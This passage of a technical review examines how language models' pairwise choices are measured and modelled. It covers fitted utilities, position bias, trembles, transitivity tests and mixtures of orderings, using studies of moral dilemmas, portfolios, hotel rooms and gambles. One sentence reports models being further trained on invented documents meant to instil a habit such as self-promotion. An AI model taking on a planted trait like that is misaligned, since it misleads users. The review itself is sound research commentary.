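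A bigger problem is that most of the pairs were easy. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times in 74% of them. This was likely by design, since a third of the scenarios describe good practice and a third describe bad practice. Suppose a model always preferred following a principle to being neutral, and being neutral to violating it, but otherwise chose at random. A ranking with those three levels would predict its choices correctly 84% of the time. The fitted utilities probably capture more than that, but their 93% should be compared with about 84%, not 50%.

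The remaining pairs don't look like coin flips either. In about 21% of pairs, the ten answers split between 3–7 and 7–3. If the order of the scenarios had no effect, at most 28% of those splits should have been exactly 5–5, but almost half were. A model that always names the first scenario splits 5–5 every time, so GPT-5.1 probably did this in many close pairs, much as GPT-4o did with $3,000 and a car.

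Ties may also account for most of the wrong predictions. Two scenarios nearly always have different scores, so one is predicted to win even where the answers tied. If half of the 1,018 ties counted as errors, ties would account for 509 of the 742 errors, and the predictions would be right for about 97% of the pairs that had a majority. If so, GPT-5.1 has a fairly consistent ordering and a position bias that decides the choice when two scenarios are close.

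### What the separate variances absorb

The Thurstonian model in both studies has no tremble rate, but its variances can do much of the same work. Suppose a chooser always prefers the parrot to the kayak and the kayak to the umbrella, and trembles 20% of the time. The better option then wins 90% of the time in all three pairs. If every option had the same variance, the model couldn't fit this: two pairs at 90% would imply 99.5% for the parrot against the umbrella. With separate variances, it comes close:

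| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 13.5 | 10 |
| Kayak | 1.3 | 1 |
| Umbrella | 0 | 0.1 |

These values predict 89% for the parrot over the kayak, 90% for the kayak over the umbrella and 91% for the parrot over the umbrella. They also imply that the preference for the parrot over the kayak is nine times as strong as that for the kayak over the umbrella. The mirror image, with the large standard deviation on the umbrella, fits equally well but implies the opposite. Both fits put the means in the right order.

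A large variance can also reflect a vague description, a position bias that affects one outcome's close comparisons, or refusals that a particular topic provokes. Each outcome has a single variance for all its comparisons, so the variance can't represent trembling that depends on the pair.

The same ambiguity affects measures of how decisive a model is. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities over 500 items and averaged $|2P-1|$ across pairs, where $P$ is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. The average is 0% if every choice is a toss-up and 100% if every choice is certain. It was 65.3% for Qwen3-14B and 84.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. After the models were trained further on invented documents meant to instil a habit, such as self-promotion, the averages fell to 33.4% and 41.6%, respectively.

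Nutter and colleagues treat the fall as damage to the models' preferences, which may be right. But a uniform tremble multiplies every $2P-1$ by $1-\alpha$, so an added tremble rate of about 49% would halve Qwen's figure without changing any preference. Smaller utility gaps could also halve it.

A test of preference strength has to depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Mazeika and colleagues ran such a test with lotteries. If the scores are utilities in the full sense, the score for a 50–50 chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between the scores for $100 and for nothing. The researchers estimated scores for lotteries in the same way as for other outcomes and compared each one with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores. The average error tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores. The same was true for events with no stated probability. For example,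 a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should score about the same as the probability-weighted average of the individual candidates' wins. For these events, the correlation between error and MMLU score was −0.68. This is better evidence than accuracy that the larger models' scores carry some information about preference strength.

They also refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after changing the language, wording, spelling and option labels, or placing the question inside a long software task. The new mean utilities correlated strongly with the old ones. A high correlation is easier to reach when outcomes differ as much as an asteroid impact and a gift of $500,000, but it isn't guaranteed. For example, when a language model played different politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only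 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

### Twelve models choose portfolios

In their investment experiment, Buchanan and Foster described each of 170 portfolios by two numbers, its expected return (2% to 18%) and its standard deviation (10% to 55%), so they knew in advance which questions were hard. Seven of their twelve models were open-weight, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the main experiment, all twelve had to answer without reasoning first.

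Before estimating any preferences, Buchanan and Foster ran six consistency tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Test | Question | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How often does the model name one of the options? | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Does it choose equally often between two identical portfolios? | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Does it favour a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk? | 1.00 for all |
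| Transitivity | If it favours A over B and B over C, does it favour A over C? | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves, does the model pass through indifference on the way to preferring it? | 1.00 for all |
| Independence | Do the odds between two portfolios stay the same after the addition of a third that is worse than both? | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Random answers would score about 0.5 on transitivity, because the test counts only triples in which the model chose A over B and B over C, which leaves only the choice between A and C to test. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 0.95. The perfect scores on monotonicity come from questions with an obviously better option, so they are weak evidence about harder questions.

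Position affects the open-weight models' choices more when the choice is difficult. When one portfolio was better in both respects, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons. When Buchanan and Foster matched two portfolios to have equal estimated utility, the models picked the same position in both orders 42% of the time. A test that used only the first kind of pair would miss this position bias.

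For the open-weight models, they then estimated risk aversion from the logits on 680 pairs, each shown in both orders. For each pair, they averaged the logit gap in favour of the same portfolio across the two orders, which removes a constant advantage for the first label. They then regressed this average on the differences in expected return and expected squared return. The coefficients give $\kappa$, the number of logits that one unit of utility adds, and $\lambda$, the model's risk aversion. For the proprietary models, they asked about each of 400 pairs 20 times in each order and fitted the same two parameters to the sampled choices by maximum likelihood.

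All twelve models were risk-averse, with estimates of $\lambda$ ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. If the standard deviation of a portfolio with a 5% expected return rose from 10% to 20%, its expected return would have to rise by about one percentage point to offset the added risk under Qwen's estimate, and by about four under Ministral's.

To check the method on known preferences, Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a $\lambda$ of 0.0001 or 0.0045. On portfolio pairs not used in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both differ from the targets by more than the standard errors can explain, but the differences are too small to matter in practice.

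### The same preferences with a worse fit

For the open-weight models, the two parameters explained 89% to 98% of the variance in the logit gaps. Buchanan and Foster had chosen the pairs to make the estimates precise, which favours large differences between portfolios. When they drew pairs at random instead, the share fell to between 48% and 71%. But the estimates of the preference parameter $\lambda$ changed little, from 0.0114 to 0.0100 for Ministral and from 0.0045 to 0.0047 for Gemma 4.

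They conclude, mainly from the independence test, that the ordering of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of preference is not. A score of 0.5 on that test means adding an inferior third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. Gemma 4's score of 0.12 corresponds to a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.92 to a factor of less than 1.2.

These scores exaggerate the difference between the two models. Gemma 4's logits respond more strongly to everything, including expected return, for which its $\kappa$ is 38 times Llama's. Dividing the change in log-odds by $\kappa$ roughly converts it to an equivalent change in return. The third portfolio's effect was equivalent to about two percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and about four for Llama, so Llama was more easily swayed despite having the best score. Among the seven open-weight models,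 those with higher $\kappa$ have lower independence scores, almost without exception. In a further training experiment with the same target risk aversion, raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 4 lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.50.

The ordering is also more stable in some models than in others. When the riskier portfolio has the higher return, $\lambda$ determines which one the model prefers, so a large change in $\lambda$ reverses some preferences. Across three wordings of the question, the estimate of $\lambda$ for Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with a paraphrase and 0.0002 when a compact list replaced the sentences. With the list, the model's estimated preferences depended almost entirely on expected return.

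### Putting a price on a hotel room

Scores can also fit a model's choices well but make little sense as values. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, free smartphone, cancellation policy and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. Each model chose in 240 pairs at temperature 0, then again with the order reversed.

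They fitted a logistic choice model with one weight for each feature. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price gives the language model's willingness to pay, the extra price that would cancel out the feature. They measured fit by McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features predict choices no better than a constant alone and 1 if they predict every choice with certainty. The pseudo-R² was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

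Since a temperature of 0 removes nearly all sampling noise, the fit falls short of 1 mostly because a weighted sum of features can't explain some of the choices. A tremble rate fitted to such data would measure the same misfit. Reusens and colleagues calculated fit on the same choices they used for estimation because they wanted to explain those choices, not predict new ones.

They also tried four smaller models but dropped them because of problems that included very low fit, a tendency to pick the first room regardless of its features, and an apparent preference for higher prices. So the three reported fits show that some models' choices follow one set of weights, but they don't show how common this is.

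The values varied widely. The value of club access was HK$849 for Gemini, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama, compared with HK$437 for human guests in an earlier study. When Reusens and colleagues deleted the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the description, Llama's figure fell to HK$864. They suspect that longer descriptions carry more weight. But a club that offers breakfast and cocktails is also worth more than one with unspecified benefits, so the test doesn't isolate length.

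When the user was described as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. Price alone predicted its choices perfectly, so no finite weights could fit them. For a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The estimate was probably so high because price hardly affected these choices, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero.

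### When choices are too predictable

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, met a similar difficulty in experiments in June 2026. They had nine models choose between sure amounts and 50–50 gambles with stakes of £0.20 to £12, and fitted several theories of choice. Versions of prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine, with prediction accuracies between 73% and 95%. The theory's loss-aversion parameter, which measures how heavily a loss counts relative to an equal gain, is about 2 in people but was estimated at between 0.88 and 1.59 for the models.

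Accuracy at the lower end of that range can mean very little. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble in 32% of cases when the gamble's expected value was higher than the sure amount and in 23% when it was lower. Someone who ignored the stakes and always predicted the sure amount would have been right about 70% of the time. Marks and Vollberg report that no theory fitted this model well.

When models choose very consistently, their choices vary too little to measure loss aversion. In a second experiment, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 decided whether to buy a stock that would rise or fall by given percentages with equal probability. In most conditions, they chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time and declined to buy when the expected values were equal. Marks and Vollberg interpreted loss aversion only where the fitted model's accuracy was below 98%, and only one condition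 of the second experiment met that criterion.

The reason is that the gains and losses came from a fixed list of 20 numbers, and the smallest ratio above 1 between any two of them is 10 to 9. If value is proportional to money, a chooser with a loss aversion of 1.01 accepts and rejects exactly the same gambles as one with 1.10. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need gambles in which the gain exceeds the loss by less than a ninth, rather than more answers to the same questions.

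Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each gain or loss would feel, and found that these ratings didn't reliably explain the choices better than the sums of money did. The ratings depended heavily on the format. In the first experiment, when GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each amount in a separate conversation, the rated intensity grew as the amount to the power of about 0.2, so winning £10 was rated only 1.6 times as good as winning £1. When GPT-5 nano rated all the amounts in one list, the power was 0.98, and winning £10 was rated 9.5 times as good.

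The list format itself may explain part of that change, but ratings also became more proportional when the models answered one question at a time and could see their earlier ratings. £10 feels better than £1 on both fitted curves, so a test of the ordering alone would give the same result for both.

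## Are the remaining contradictions noise or several orderings?

Even when one score per option predicts most of a language model's choices, some choices still contradict each other. A constant tremble rate can't produce a lasting cycle, because fair coin flips don't change which of two options the model chooses more often in the long run. Chawla and colleagues propose that the contradictions arise because a language model has several orderings, each internally consistent, and different ones determine its choices on different occasions. Economists' random preference models make much the same assumption about people.

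### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

Suppose three voters rank a parrot, a kayak and an umbrella:

- Ada: parrot, kayak, umbrella
- Ben: kayak, umbrella, parrot
- Cleo: umbrella, parrot, kayak

Ada and Cleo prefer the parrot to the kayak, Ada and Ben prefer the kayak to the umbrella, and Ben and Cleo prefer the umbrella to the parrot. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, although no voter has cyclic preferences. Ramon Llull described the problem in the 13th century when writing about church elections, and the Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785.

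A language model could behave like the voters if it had three orderings and followed one of them at random in each conversation. It would pick the parrot over the kayak, the kayak over the umbrella, and the umbrella over the parrot, each 67% of the time. A tremble rate of 0.2 would lower all three figures to 63% and leave the cycle in place.

A mixture of orderings limits how strong such a cycle can be. Any single ordering agrees with at most two of the three statements "parrot over kayak", "kayak over umbrella" and "umbrella over parrot", so the three rates in a mixture can't add up to more than 200%. If a model made each of these choices 80% of the time, the total would be 240%, which no mixture of orderings could explain.

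Chawla and colleagues suggest that training could give a language model several orderings. Developers train it on text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then on feedback from many people who may judge the same answers differently.

### A test for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks. The models compared 50 jokes by how funny they were, 50 US cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 pedestrians by which one a runaway car should sacrifice. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. For each of the 1,225 pairs in a task, they used four wordings of the instructions and showed the options in both orders, with random letters as labels. They sampled every version repeatedly at the model's default temperature.

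Their test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, in five steps:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against all the others (its Borda count) and line the items up from highest to lowest.
2. For every three items A, B and C in that line, find how far A's win rate over C falls short of the minimum that strong transitivity requires, which is the larger of the other two rates. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. If A's rate over C is high enough, it is zero. Average the shortfalls over all triples.
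3. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the gap between the two Borda counts. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls and passes through 50% at a gap of zero.
4. Simulate 1,000 data sets from this curve, with the same number of answers per pair as in the real data, and calculate the average shortfall in each.
5. Reject a single ordering if hardly any simulated shortfall is as large as the real one.

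The test rejected a single ordering for nearly every model and task. Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test separately for each wording and order, and every result was still significant at the 5% level. The typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. With so many answers, even a trivial excess can be statistically significant, so the size of the excess is more informative than its significance level.

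Step 3 is only approximate when the items' scores are far apart. Borda counts then bunch together at the top and bottom of the line, so the same utility gap corresponds to different Borda gaps depending on where it falls. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test for the same family of models with proven limits on its error rates, but the researcher must specify the curve in advance.

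### Strong violations without a cycle

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices if the noise is independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every option's utility varies by the same amount. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, which doesn't assume this because it gives each option its own variance.

Suppose the parrot has a mean utility of 2, the kayak 1 and the umbrella 0. The parrot and the kayak each have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the umbrella's is 5, perhaps because its value depends on what weather the model assumes. The parrot then beats the kayak 92% of the time, and the kayak beats the umbrella 58% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the parrot to beat the umbrella at least 92% of the time, but it does so only 65% of the time, a shortfall of 27 points even though there is one clear ordering.

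Two other kinds of noise have a similar effect:

| Source of the violation | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's utility varies much more than the others' | 92% | 58% | 65% |
| The model trembles on 80% of the questions about A and C | 80% | 80% | 59% |
| A is the same as B plus $10, and C is something quite different | 99% | 51% | 52% |

The last row is an example of correlated noise. Whatever makes a kayak seem attractive on one occasion also makes the same kayak plus $10 seem attractive, so the model almost always chooses the kayak with the money. But adding $10 hardly affects the choice between a kayak and a parrot. The Moral Machine items overlap similarly, since the same type of pedestrian can appear crossing legally or illegally. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from several orderings.

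None of the three rows contains a cycle. With independent normal noise, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the variances, and fair trembles preserve the favourite in every pair even if their rate differs between pairs. These explanations can therefore account for violations of strong transitivity but not of weak transitivity. A cycle too large to be sampling error is much better evidence against a single ordering than a violation of strong transitivity alone.

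Chawla and colleagues give one example of a cycle, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the Moral Machine. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. If those majorities are real, neither trembles nor unequal variances can explain the cycle. But this is one triple out of 19,600, and among that many, some near ties will form cycles by chance. Their published tables give the size and frequency of strong violations but don't report cycles separately.

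Violations of strong transitivity can be much more common than violations of weak transitivity. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a model that judges statements in pairs. Weak transitivity held in 98.4% of ordered triples and strong transitivity in 80.2%. Counting strong violations instead of weak ones would therefore give about twelve times as many contradictions.

Strong violations can still be an early sign of a cyclic tendency. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024), whose work Chawla and colleagues adapted for their test, split preferences into a part that follows scores and a cyclic part, such as one that favors A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the utility gaps are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C, a cyclic part of size $c$ changes them to $1+c$, $1+c$ and $2-c$. Strong transitivity fails once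 $c$ exceeds 0.5, but C becomes preferred to A only once $c$ exceeds 2. A moderate cyclic part therefore shows up only as a strong violation and looks the same as unequal variances.

### Fixing the order can create a cycle

Position bias complicates the tests that Chawla and colleagues ran within a single order. Suppose a model's scores are 1.4 for the parrot, 0.7 for the kayak and 0 for the umbrella, and whichever option comes first gains 1. In one set of questions, the umbrella always comes first and the kayak comes before the parrot. The results are:

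- umbrella over kayak: 57%
- kayak over parrot: 57%
- parrot over umbrella: 60%

This is a cycle, even though the model has one set of scores and the same position bias throughout. Averaging over the two presentation orders removes the cycle because it preserves the direction of every preference.

So keeping the order fixed, which Chawla and colleagues used as a control for position bias, can create the violations. Their main test pools both orders, which avoids this problem, but it also pools four wordings. If the model ranks the items differently under different wordings, pooling can produce contradictions that no single wording would. A test that used one wording and averaged over both orders would avoid both problems. Chawla and colleagues describe how to average over the orders, but their table of controls covers only fixed orders.

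### A mixture of orderings with trembles

To describe several orderings at once, Chawla and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model with trembles. For each comparison, chance selects one of up to five components. Component $k$ has its own score $u_{ik}$ for every item $i$, its own tremble rate $\alpha_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$, which is the probability of selecting it. The chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

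$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(u_{ik}-u_{jk})}}\right]$$

With one component, this is the tremble model from earlier sections. Chawla and colleagues fitted it by Bayesian methods, with a prior that favours a small number of components. They summarised the result as an effective number of components, which takes account of the weights:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k\ln\pi_k\Big)$$

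Two equally common orderings give 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The table shows the estimates for each model and task. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
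| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

Neither the model nor the type of task predicts the number of orderings. Gemma 4 has one ordering for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes, and OLMo 3 has one for half-lives but almost five for city populations. Estimates near five are close to the method's maximum, so they may mean that the model has more than five orderings, or that a small number of orderings is the wrong description.

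The number of orderings the mixture model finds doesn't match the transitivity test results well. When Chawla and colleagues fixed the wording and option order, OLMo 3's choices about half-lives had one of the five largest excess shortfalls, yet the mixture model found only one ordering in the pooled data. For gpt-oss-20b on the Moral Machine, the model found almost four orderings, but the excess shortfall was only about a third as large. Position bias could explain a case like OLMo 3's, since it can cause transitivity violations within a fixed option order that disappear when both orders are pooled.

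The meaning of "selecting an ordering" also depends on how the model answers. A reasoning model might consider different things in different conversations and so rank the options differently. If a model answers without reasoning first, the mixture of orderings describes a pattern in its fixed probabilities, and no event in the conversation corresponds to selecting one.

### Moral rankings in people and two Gemma models

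The Moral Machine results are the easiest to interpret. In the human data, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals for saving. A second component, with 26%, ranks doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. Chawla and colleagues don't interpret the third ranking, which has the remaining 15%. Because these data come from many people, the components may represent groups who disagree rather than individuals who change their minds.

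Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model from the same family, has two components that match neither of the main human ones. Under one of its components, the model saves pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

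Chawla and colleagues also found that overall rankings can hide similarities and differences between models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b have some similar components even though their overall rankings are dissimilar. Qwen 3.6 and gpt-oss-20b have similar overall rankings, but some of their components disagree. Some of this overlap could be accidental, because five components in one model and four in another make 20 possible pairs, and a few of those should look moderately alike by chance.

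### Denver, third or forty-first

When questions have correct answers, a model's conflicting orderings can't all be reasonable opinions. DeepSeek-R1 14B's largest component ranks Denver 41st by population among the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third. Denver is actually the 19th largest US city. Qwen 2.5 14B is similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion because the errors concentrate on particular cities.

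A single misplaced city can cause many violations of strong transitivity without any cycle. Suppose Denver ranks third 40% of the time and 41st otherwise, while all the other cities stay in the same order. The 10th city nearly always beats the 20th, and both beat Denver 60% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the 10th city to beat Denver nearly always, which is about 40 points more often than it does. There is still no cycle, because one ordering predicts the majority choice in every pair.

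Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7% for the data set. An appendix gives an overall rate of 42% for the same model, so the two calculations probably count violations differently.

Describing this as two complete rankings of American cities seems excessive when the uncertainty may concern only Denver. A Thurstonian model with a large variance for Denver might fit nearly as well, but it makes different predictions. If Denver alternates between third and 41st, it should beat the 10th, 20th and 30th cities equally often. If its utility follows a normal distribution, its win rate should rise steadily as its opponents get smaller.

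### Predicting hidden pairs

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra components improve prediction by hiding all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitting their models to the rest, and repeating this until they had hidden every pair once. They compared the mixture with plain Bradley–Terry and with a single Bradley–Terry ordering plus trembles. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden win rates at least as well as both. The improvement was largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, with little or none on jokes and populations.

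They attribute the small gains to those two tasks having nearly a single ordering. But by their own counts, five of the seven models have more than 1.5 effective components on jokes, and four have more than 2 on populations. In some of these cases, the extra orderings in the mixture evidently didn't improve its predictions.

Where the mixture predicted better, a single set of scores with a constant tremble rate was too simple. But Chawla and colleagues didn't compare the mixture with other flexible models, such as one with a separate variance for each item. So the better predictions are evidence for several orderings over constant-rate trembles, but not over more complicated kinds of noise.

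### When the method finds the right orderings

Chawla and colleagues also tested whether their method could recover known orderings from simulated data. With one component, the estimated scores were almost perfect. With five, the correlation between true and estimated scores was still 0.95 in their example, but estimates for rare components were less accurate and the estimated tremble rates were consistently too low. Recovery was poor when many components were similar to one another. It was also poor when most answers were coin flips, regardless of the number of components.

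They report good recovery for up to four components, although the simulations they list have one, two, three or five. They generated all the data from the mixture model. The simulations therefore show that the method can find several orderings when they exist, but not whether it would also report several when there is only one ordering with unequal variances. One could test this by simulating data from a single ordering with unequal variances and counting the components the method finds.

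In one case, no method based on win rates can separate trembles from several orderings. Suppose a model follows one ordering for 80% of its choices and the exact reverse for the other 20%. The option ranked higher in the main ordering then wins 80% of the time, exactly as it would under a single ordering with a tremble rate of 0.4. Only the prior can favor one description over the other. This may partly explain why the estimated tremble rates were too low with five components, since components that partly oppose each other can account for some of the coin flips.

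A reversed ordering may also come from misreading the question rather than from a second set of values. For example, a language model that sometimes took "sacrifice" to mean "save" would produce a reversed ordering on the Moral Machine.

### Choices that no mixture can explain

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested mixtures of any number of orderings. They compared seven options at a time, and the 200% limit on each triple is not a complete test for more than five. They therefore checked by computer whether any weighted combination of the 5,040 possible orderings would reproduce the choice probabilities.

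Choices can meet their criterion and violate weak transitivity, or the reverse. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the majorities form a cycle, but the rates add up to only 180%, so a mixture of orderings can produce them. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C beats A half the time, one ordering fits every majority, but the rates add up to 250%, above the 200% limit for a mixture. Trembles confined to one pair can therefore produce choices that no mixture can match. In the earlier example, with trembles on 80% of the questions about A and C, the rates add up to 201%, just over the limit.

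Passing the test is not evidence for several orderings. Choices generated by the Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models also pass, because each set of random utilities drawn puts the options in some order. Any triple also passes if its three choice rates all lie between one third and two thirds. Failing is more informative because it rules out all these models.

Wasson and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong broke one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Each model judged six sets of examples in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer, so there was no sampling error. Thirty-six of the 60 sets fitted one ordering in the weak sense, and only 13 fitted any mixture of orderings.

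This is weaker evidence against mixtures than it looks, because Wasson and colleagues tested the two orders separately, and position bias can push the total past the 200% limit. If the gap between neighbouring options is raised to 4 and the position effect to 6 in the earlier example with the umbrella listed first, each option in the cycle beats the next 88% of the time, for a total of 264%. In their data, the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of the 30 comparisons between orders. In one case, physical harm fell from the worst wrong in Grok's ranking to the second least bad.

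Averaging both orders within each set would show how much of the failure comes from position. Wasson and colleagues instead averaged over all 12 sets for each model. Four of the five averages fitted a mixture, including Gemini's, although none of Gemini's 12 individual sets did. They explain that averaging can create a fit to a mixture but can never remove one. It can also create a cycle. In their example, A beats B 90% of the time in one set, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. In another set, the corresponding rates are 20%, 90% and 0%. Each set has a consistent ordering, but on average A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chawla and colleagues pooled four wordings before fitting their mixture, so some of their components may also reflect differences between wordings.

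### Comparing one attribute at a time

A single chooser with a fixed rule can also produce cycles. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75 up to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone who takes the larger prize when the chances are close, but the better chance when they are far apart, prefers each gamble to the next one in the list but the last one to the first. Such a rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, produces cycles without random answers or changing values.

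*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tested 20 open-weight models on Tversky's gambles and similar ones, averaging over both orders. Of the 6,000 triples, 222 formed a cycle in the direction Tversky's rule predicts and 108 in the opposite direction. Sampling or trembles around near ties alone would give little reason to expect one direction to be twice as common. But one model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222, and five models had more cycles in the opposite direction.

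Mixtures fitted these data in about 25 of 30 cases per model at a temperature of 0.2 and 28 at a temperature of 2, far more often than they fitted Wasson and colleagues' moral judgments. Averaging over the orders may have helped, and so may having five options instead of seven. The rise with temperature is probably an artefact, because higher temperatures move all the rates towards 50%, where every triple passes.

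People don't all fit one explanation either. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed its data on 30 people, who had each answered 200 questions about gambles. A model in which a person's ordering changes but they make no errors best fit six people, and a model with one ordering plus errors best fit eight. A model that allows cyclic preferences best fit another seven, and the evidence for the remaining nine was too weak to decide. If language models differ as much as these people did, one explanation is unlikely to fit all of them.

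### Asking related questions in one conversation

The mixture model uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, so it ignores which answers occurred together. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, shows that a person who is always consistent within a round can have nearly the same win rates as one who never is. In his example, a person chooses between each pair of A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In one version, the person follows three different orderings in 33, 33 and 34 rounds. In another, the choices in every round form a cycle, which runs one way in 66 rounds and the other way in 34. The win rates round the cycle are 66%, 67% and 67% in the first version and 66% for every pair in the second.

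With a language model, a researcher could ask all three questions in one conversation. If the model has the three equally common orderings from the voting example, a tremble rate of 0.2, and keeps one ordering for the whole conversation, 9% of conversations contain a cycle, always because of trembles. If it selects a new ordering for each answer, 30% of conversations contain a cycle, although the win rates are the same.

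Repeating a question within the conversation would help to measure the trembles. Birnbaum's true-and-error model assumes that preferences stay fixed within a round while errors occur independently, with a separate error rate for each question. In the same example, a model that keeps its ordering within a conversation would contradict itself on 18% of questions repeated in that conversation, but on 46% of those repeated in a new one, because its ordering can change between conversations. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) takes a related approach to ranking tasks by measuring consistency within a run separately from variation between runs.

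Psychologists disagree about whether people's answers within a round are independent. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) recommends separating related questions with unrelated ones so that researchers can treat the answers as independent. With five options, researchers then need only 10 probabilities, one for each pair, instead of 1,023 for the possible patterns of answers. Birnbaum argues that independence often fails, while *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) objects that his tests for it have unknown error rates. With language models, researchers can guarantee independence for a fixed prompt by starting a new conversation for each answer, so they can compare answers from separate conversations with answers from a single conversation.

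A serious drawback of a shared conversation is that the model can read its earlier answers and may copy them or react against them. When Song and colleagues showed each of 12 models its ten most recent choices, the number of cases that satisfied weak transitivity fell from about 23 to 11 out of 30, and the number that fitted a mixture fell from 26 to 17. The results also depended heavily on the sequence of questions. For base Llama 2 13B, the number that fitted a mixture ranged from 0 to 30.

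There may be a way round this with a reasoning model. The researcher could have the model write down what matters to it in the choice, copy that text into three new conversations, and ask one question in each. The model would then work from the same considerations each time without seeing its other answers. If the answers are much more consistent with each other when the conversations share this text than when each starts afresh, the changing orderings probably come from the reasoning.

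## Which shifts in a model's answers will more sampling not remove?

Suppose a model picks the parrot 55% of the time on average across many reasonable ways of asking, but one wording lowers that to 45%. Collecting more answers with that wording averages out the random sampling error and gives a more precise estimate of the wording's effect, but doesn't remove the effect, because it is systematic.

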